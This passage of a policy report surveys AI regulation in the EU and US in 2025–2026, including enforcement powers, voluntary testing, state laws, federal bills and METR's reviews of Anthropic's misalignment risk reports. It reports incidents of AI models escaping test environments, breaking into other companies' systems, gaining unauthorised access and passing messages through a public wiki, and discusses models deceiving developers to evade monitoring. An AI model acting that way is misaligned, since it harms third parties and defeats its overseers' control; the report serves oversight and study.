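The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and submits a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company has to report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model was involved, and can't wait for its investigation to prove the connection.

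### What the Commission can do

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. The Commission's powers are in four articles of the act:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
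| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Christoph estimates that a 3% fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. Article 101 itself sets a single maximum for all these breaches, so the fine for a misleading answer can be as high as the fine for failing to assess a risk.

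The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations. The Commission can ask for the model's parameters and source code, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are testing. It may appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

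The same regulation lets the Commission take urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. If the Commission finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market. This may be its most useful power, since in Italy's case against ChatGPT the order to stop achieved more than the fine. Fining a provider under the AI Act could be slow, because the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can then go to court. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

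An order against a provider would affect its customers too. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to record the model's availability in the EU as a separate risk and to practice switching to another provider. For the bank, this would mean testing its assistant on a second model before it needs one.

### The size of the enforcement team

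*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the AI Office. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described these posts as an expansion already under way, but Soares reports that they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

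If five people spent 20 business days on each of the four compulsory risks, evaluating one model would take 400 working days, nearly two years of one person's time. At that rate, the team of 38 could evaluate roughly 20 models a year if it did nothing else, but it also has to read reports, investigate incidents and answer companies' questions. Outside experts can help, though Christoph warns that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Christoph also cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

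### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers for the first time on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office expected providers to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

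Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some leading developers received no request at this stage because, Virkkunen said, the Commission was already in close contact with them.

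Two incidents soon tested that approach. In July two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

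By then the Commission had also become more forceful in public. On 11 September, according to Cornelißen, a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The spokesman would not say when OpenAI had reported a separate incident, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Article 55 requires companies to report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. On 9 October the Commission convened its panel of independent scientists to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

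In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The EU's cybersecurity agency had been testing models from both companies since September, but this does not appear to have been a formal evaluation under Article 92. By early December the Commission had announced no such evaluation, no order to change or withdraw a model, and no fine under these rules.

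### Whether the act covers an escape during testing

The Commission may have trouble going further in these cases because the act might not cover them. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from its test environment. Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exclusion puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

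The lawyers' reading of the exemption fits an unreleased model more naturally than one that customers already use. Stan identifies one of the two models in the Hugging Face case as OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the market, OpenAI could not easily describe the test as pre-release.

The Code supports the opposite view. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, expressly including development before release. The Code also lists isolated test environments among the measures that stop a model from copying itself. However, a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of a law. The Commission would have a stronger argument if it treated an escape as evidence about models already on sale. If a company's containment failed in July, the Commission can reasonably ask whether the safety case for the company's current products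 relied on the same containment.

A narrow reading of the act would leave a serious gap, because a model that can attack other companies is dangerous as soon as it exists and may harm them before its developer has decided whether to sell it.

### Cooperation or verification

According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and uses formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. This approach has good reasons behind it, since the rules are new, the staff is small, and a company may explain an unclear test faster in a meeting than in a legal reply. Dialogue can also produce binding results, because if a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them compulsory under Article 93. Christoph notes that the Commission imposed no fines in the first year of its early cases against large online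 platforms, but its investigations still led platforms to take the rules more seriously.

Critics say the AI Office relies too much on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. Before the powers took effect, one campaigner told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

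The objection is strong because the provider controls most of the evidence. It chooses the tiers, the margin and the outside evaluators, and writes the report. An official who reads that a model completed 52 tasks out of 100 can check the arithmetic and look at five examples, but cannot tell from the report whether better tools would have raised the result to 57. A formal request for information does not solve this problem because the provider also supplies the answer. The threat of a fine does, however, give the provider a reason to be accurate.

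Cooperation was therefore a sensible way to begin, but the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily were not enough. A formal evaluation of one leading model would be a proportionate next step. The Commission would not have to prove an infringement first, and it would learn whether the AI Office's own testers get the same results as the company. The Commission faces political pressure not to go further. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that the bloc would pay "a very big price". An evaluation would be less provocative than a fine, and its results would give the Commission better grounds for deciding whether a fine or an order is necessary.

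## Voluntary government testing and American state laws, 2023 to 2026

Britain and the United States have tested frontier models since 2024, but neither has a law requiring developers to take part, so their testing institutes depend on agreements with the companies. The binding American rules for these models are state laws, which the federal government has tried to block.

### The two testing institutes

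Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the government's technology department. Its staff test whether a model can help someone make chemical or biological weapons or break into computer systems, and whether it can carry out long tasks without human control. They also try to get round the model's safeguards. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models.

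The American institute opened at NIST about the same time. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and told it to focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also tests foreign models, such as those from China's DeepSeek. In May 2026 more technology companies agreed to share models with the government for national security reasons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

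In a typical test, the developer gives the institute access to a model days or weeks before launch, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers will get. Testers ask technical questions with known answers, set the model tasks on an isolated computer network, and have specialists try to make it answer questions it should refuse. They send the results to the developer, which decides what to change and when to launch. Neither institute can compel a developer to provide a model, allow more time for testing or stop a release. The bank also learns little about its assistant from these tests, because a model that can't help someone build weapons can still give a customer the wrong card fee.

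No statute establishes the American centre, so an administration can change its name, task or reporting line at will. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June that would have written the centre into law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. That would have made the centre harder to abolish, but its director would still have answered to a member of the president's cabinet.

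### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks for months. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in their statements after the announcement. The White House planned a ceremony on 21 May to sign an order on government testing, but postponed it because of concerns about American competitiveness. President Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, with the government's review period cut from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

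The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing will count.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
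4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer, although Taft and others describe the review as taking place before public release. Trusted partners can include operators of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order lists community banks among the organisations that agencies should help to get such models. A small bank might therefore use a covered model to find weaknesses in its own software before criminals have an equally capable model.

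The order covers fewer dangers than the two institutes do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. NIST, which houses the American testing centre, has only a consulting role.

Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it creates. According to a reprint, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC reported in July that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

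Both accounts can be true, because a company may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that is also a large customer. Anthropic had earlier resisted the Pentagon's demands to loosen safeguards on military use of its models. The Washington Examiner recounts that Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and that several lawsuits followed. Developers aware of this dispute may treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

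### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews by its internal deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. After officials met large technology companies on 4 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the reviews would exempt lower-cost "open" models.

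In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argue in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews frontier models. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to the American models that much of its work focuses on. The framework appears to have remained unpublished in early December.

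The government has also not published an assessment of any model under the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how many models the NSA has designated, whether any developer refused a review, or whether a result ever delayed a release. The evidence that officials influence releases comes from press reports and observers such as Conner, who calls the system "de facto" licensing.

### The September accord and the Paris Call

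On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord with President Trump, who published it on Truth Social, his social network. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They agreed to four layers of control over frontier models but set no dates. In early December they agreed deadlines with a White House task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

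| Layer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the audit |
| An independent committee of the board | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

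This arrangement resembles the separation of responsibilities in the EU's Code of Practice, and it would be an improvement at a company that lacked it. But each company chooses its own auditor and writes the standards the auditor will apply. An auditor hired on 31 December might also have to wait a month for those standards.

The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

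France led a similar international effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but agreed no common limits on risk. They also set no deadlines, which will make it hard to show that a signatory has broken its promise. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, Google and Meta only the American one, and Microsoft only the French one. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call.

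### California's SB 53

American states have put some of these promises into law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for failing to take care to prevent catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, observed that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. The first of these bills to become law was California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026.

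SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Who has it | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Large developers | Explain how the company sets danger thresholds, tests and secures its models, uses outside evaluators and decides on releases; review this every year |
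| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish the model's intended uses and restrictions by the time of release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
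| Reports on internal use | Large developers | Send the same office summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers; large developers must also provide an anonymous channel |

The risk assessments concern only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A loan-scoring system that wrongly refused thousands of people would be outside this definition.

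The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that most categories require actual harm, such as death, bodily injury or property loss. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring can count without such harm if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. As far as is publicly known, the July break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 would probably require a report only if OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI in this way. A law meant to give early warning of catastrophes should cover a break-in like this.

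The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Violations include false statements about catastrophic risk and, most importantly, failure to follow the company's own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, though a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

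The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation in February 2026. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that whether a company has complied can depend on how it words its own framework. California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

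### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the main thresholds are the same in both laws.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
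| Who oversees developers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The new office may be the most important difference. It can make rules and charge developers for its costs, while California's emergency office mainly collects reports. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies that know more about their products than the regulator does.

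The version that New York's legislature first passed also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act dropped that rule. As in California, a developer can comply by disclosing its method and following it, and no state official has to agree that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### State rules for deployers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind the company that developed the bank's model, but Colorado tried to regulate the bank as well. Its AI Act of 2024 required deployers of high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets a loan, to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year. The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that xAI then sued to block the law and that the federal Justice Department joined the case against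 the state.

In May 2026, before the duties took effect, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the risk management programme and the impact assessment. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps to make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. This helps applicants who use these rights after the bank refuses them. But the bank no longer has to look for a pattern of wrong refusals before launching the system, and an individual applicant can't see such a pattern.

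California's privacy rules still require a risk assessment in advance. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, in force since January 2026, apply to larger businesses and to those that handle many people's data. These businesses must assess the risks before they sell personal data, process sensitive data, or use an automated system to replace human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about a job, a loan or medical care. They must also do so before using personal data to train such a system.

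The business must describe its purpose specifically, list the data, and compare the benefits with the harms to people's privacy. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing if the risks outweigh the benefits. An executive must attest to the agency that the business did the assessment, and the agency or the attorney general can require the business to submit the full assessment within 30 days. For uses that began before 2026, businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. The first filings are due in April 2028, so it is too early to judge how the agency will enforce these duties.

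Much of this would not apply to the bank, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law. That includes most of what customers tell a bank when they apply for a loan. The exemption does not cover job applicants' data, so the bank would need an assessment if it let a language model reject candidates without meaningful human review.

### The attempt to override state law

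The federal effort to block such laws began in Congress, with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, and states that had them risked losing some federal broadband money.

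An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. To override a state statute, the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling. The Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit over Colorado's law, but the state changed the law before Congress or a court had overridden it. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but businesses and the governor had wanted a narrower law since 2024. As of early December 2026, no court or federal statute appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

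The attempt in Congress has weakened over the past six months. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have regulated frontier developers federally and overridden several state laws. Its safety rules were broader than the states' in one respect, since an incident could be reportable without actual harm, according to the FPF analysis. Bullock, who works at a research institute on law and AI, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state laws.

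The sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and neither do the two rival bills that appeared in early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call these two bills a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

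### Three federal bills

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and whether a developer must wait for permission.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
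| Who assesses the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Is approval needed before release? | No general licence | Yes | No general licence, but the model must meet government safety standards |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Secretary of Commerce |

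Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would avoid the gap the EU faces over accidents during testing. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and require humans to oversee AI research done by AI systems. Most of the measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

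The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the revised version by 4 December. None of the bills is close to becoming law, and the president has preferred voluntary commitments.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

The case for compulsory tests starts with the fact that developers can skip voluntary ones when they have the most to lose. Suppose two companies plan to launch rival models in March, and one delays by 30 days so that the government can finish its tests. The other gains a month of sales, which gives the company that waited a reason not to do so next time. A legal duty would impose the same delay on both companies and let testers see models that developers would rather not show them.

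Another argument for a statute has become stronger since June. If officials already influence releases through private requests, a statute could require them to use published criteria, give reasons and answer to a court. The current system has some of the drawbacks of licensing without these protections. A regulator with the power to block a model could still misuse that power, and the reports about White House contact with CAISI's staff are a reason to make the regulator legally independent from the start.

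Opponents reply that compulsory tests would entrench the largest companies, because a test costs a small developer as much as a large one. A hypothetical $5 million assessment would cost 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion and 10% for one with $50 million. The larger company can also afford lawyers who know the regulator, and a month's delay might leave a start-up short of cash.

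The size of this problem depends on the threshold. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, the computing costs about $140 million, so a $5 million test would add less than 4%. A company that can pay for such training can probably pay for the test. The objection would be much stronger against a law that covered every developer. The original FRONTIER Act reduced the burden by varying duties with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

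Secrecy can also favour large companies. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed its framework to a selected group and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The companies at the preview can plan releases around criteria that excluded start-ups have not seen and cannot prepare for. Publishing the unclassified parts of the framework would reduce this advantage without weakening the tests.

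Deciding who should do the testing is harder. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act favour private verifiers because legislation cannot keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this model, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for results. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, this market would have the same weakness as ISO certification, so the government would have to check the verifiers' work and exclude those who missed obvious dangers.

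The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposal for mandatory assessments, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If five developers each released six models a year and each test took 30 days, the centre would need to run two or three tests at once, and more when releases coincided. That seems feasible for a well-funded agency. Government testers can also use classified information about threats that a private firm may not see. Congress would have to fund the centre before the requirement took effect, because an understaffed centre would either delay every release or approve models it had barely tested.

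## What checks on the assessments have found, 2023 to 2026

Most of the rules described so far leave organisations to assess themselves. Researchers, auditors and journalists have checked some of the results. Their best evidence on whether organisations do the required assessments at all comes from checks on compliance with a New York City law on hiring software, which covers many tools besides language models.

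### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to select job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish 0.7 and keep using the tool.

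For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer whose tool has a bad ratio therefore has a reason to decide that the law does not apply. There is no public list of employers that use such tools, so the researchers could not tell whether an employer that had not posted the documents was breaking the law or was not covered by it.

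In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and staff sent about three quarters of them to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies.

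The last comparison is the most useful for other laws because it shows that a low number of violations can mean either that companies comply or that officials have not looked hard. No one could tell which from the department's own figures. For the same reason, the lack of announced penalties under California's SB 53 after eleven months is weak evidence that companies are complying.

### Promises by AI companies

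Sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was little more than half. For protecting model parameters against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only public evidence, so the scores are a better measure of disclosure than of conduct. For example, a company with good security that it keeps secret would also score zero.

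Safety frameworks have become normal among the leading developers, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. The criteria reflect the researchers' view of good practice, and a company may do more than it writes down, but outsiders cannot hold it to steps that its framework omits.

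Companies also disagree with their critics about what a promise covers, including whether it applies to a release labelled experimental. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and it had described the March version as experimental.

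A company can also change its commitments. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). That is a reasonable argument about a policy written in 2023 for models that did not yet exist. But a study of whether Anthropic follows its current policy would not show that the most demanding part of the old one had been removed.

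Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of compliance with the EU's Code of Practice. Outsiders rarely see the signatories' full frameworks and Model Reports, and answers to the AI Office's information requests are not public.

There is even less evidence about deployers. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 professionals in fields such as law, healthcare and commerce between July and September 2024. Many were managing the risks of language models themselves. They deleted names, kept their requests vague or entered false details to protect clients, and treated every answer as an unchecked draft. One analyst complained that this only added to the work of auditing. A corporate lawyer described working in a "gray area" because the company had no formal policy on AI. The sample is too small to show how common these practices are, and the researchers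 deliberately chose fields with heavy legal duties. The interviews still suggest a risk the bank could miss, because even a thorough assessment of its website assistant would not cover an employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a public chatbot.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside checks of an AI company's risk assessment come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In 2026 it reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe.

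Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages. One section deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic builds its case as a chain of claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low.
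3. Severe misalignment that is present throughout a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances may have escaped notice, but its expected harm is low.
5. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known or occasional kinds.
6. They are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the pervasive kind.

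Two further claims are that Anthropic has considered enough ways harm could happen and that nobody is likely to have deliberately misaligned a model. The overall rating for misalignment was "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

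The bank's assistant is similar, because much of its safety comes from being unable to move money. METR's agreement rests mostly on the first claim in Anthropic's chain, which becomes harder to defend as models become more capable. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that relevant abilities will change suddenly as models grow. A "low" rating for July is therefore weak evidence about a model released in December, unless the other claims have become stronger.

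For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

Earlier reviews had found similar weaknesses. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. In the February version of that review, METR (2026) doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, since it had missed some misaligned behaviour. In May, a separate review by METR (2026) covered the risk that AI would automate AI research and speed it up dangerously, and found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support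 its conclusion. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed. An outside reviewer can improve an assessment without legal power, at least when the company is willing.

In November METR returned to the same subject with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since the previous report, which makes the two reports harder to compare.

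Greater access also brought more secrecy. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central evidence, much of which METR thought could be interpreted in several ways.

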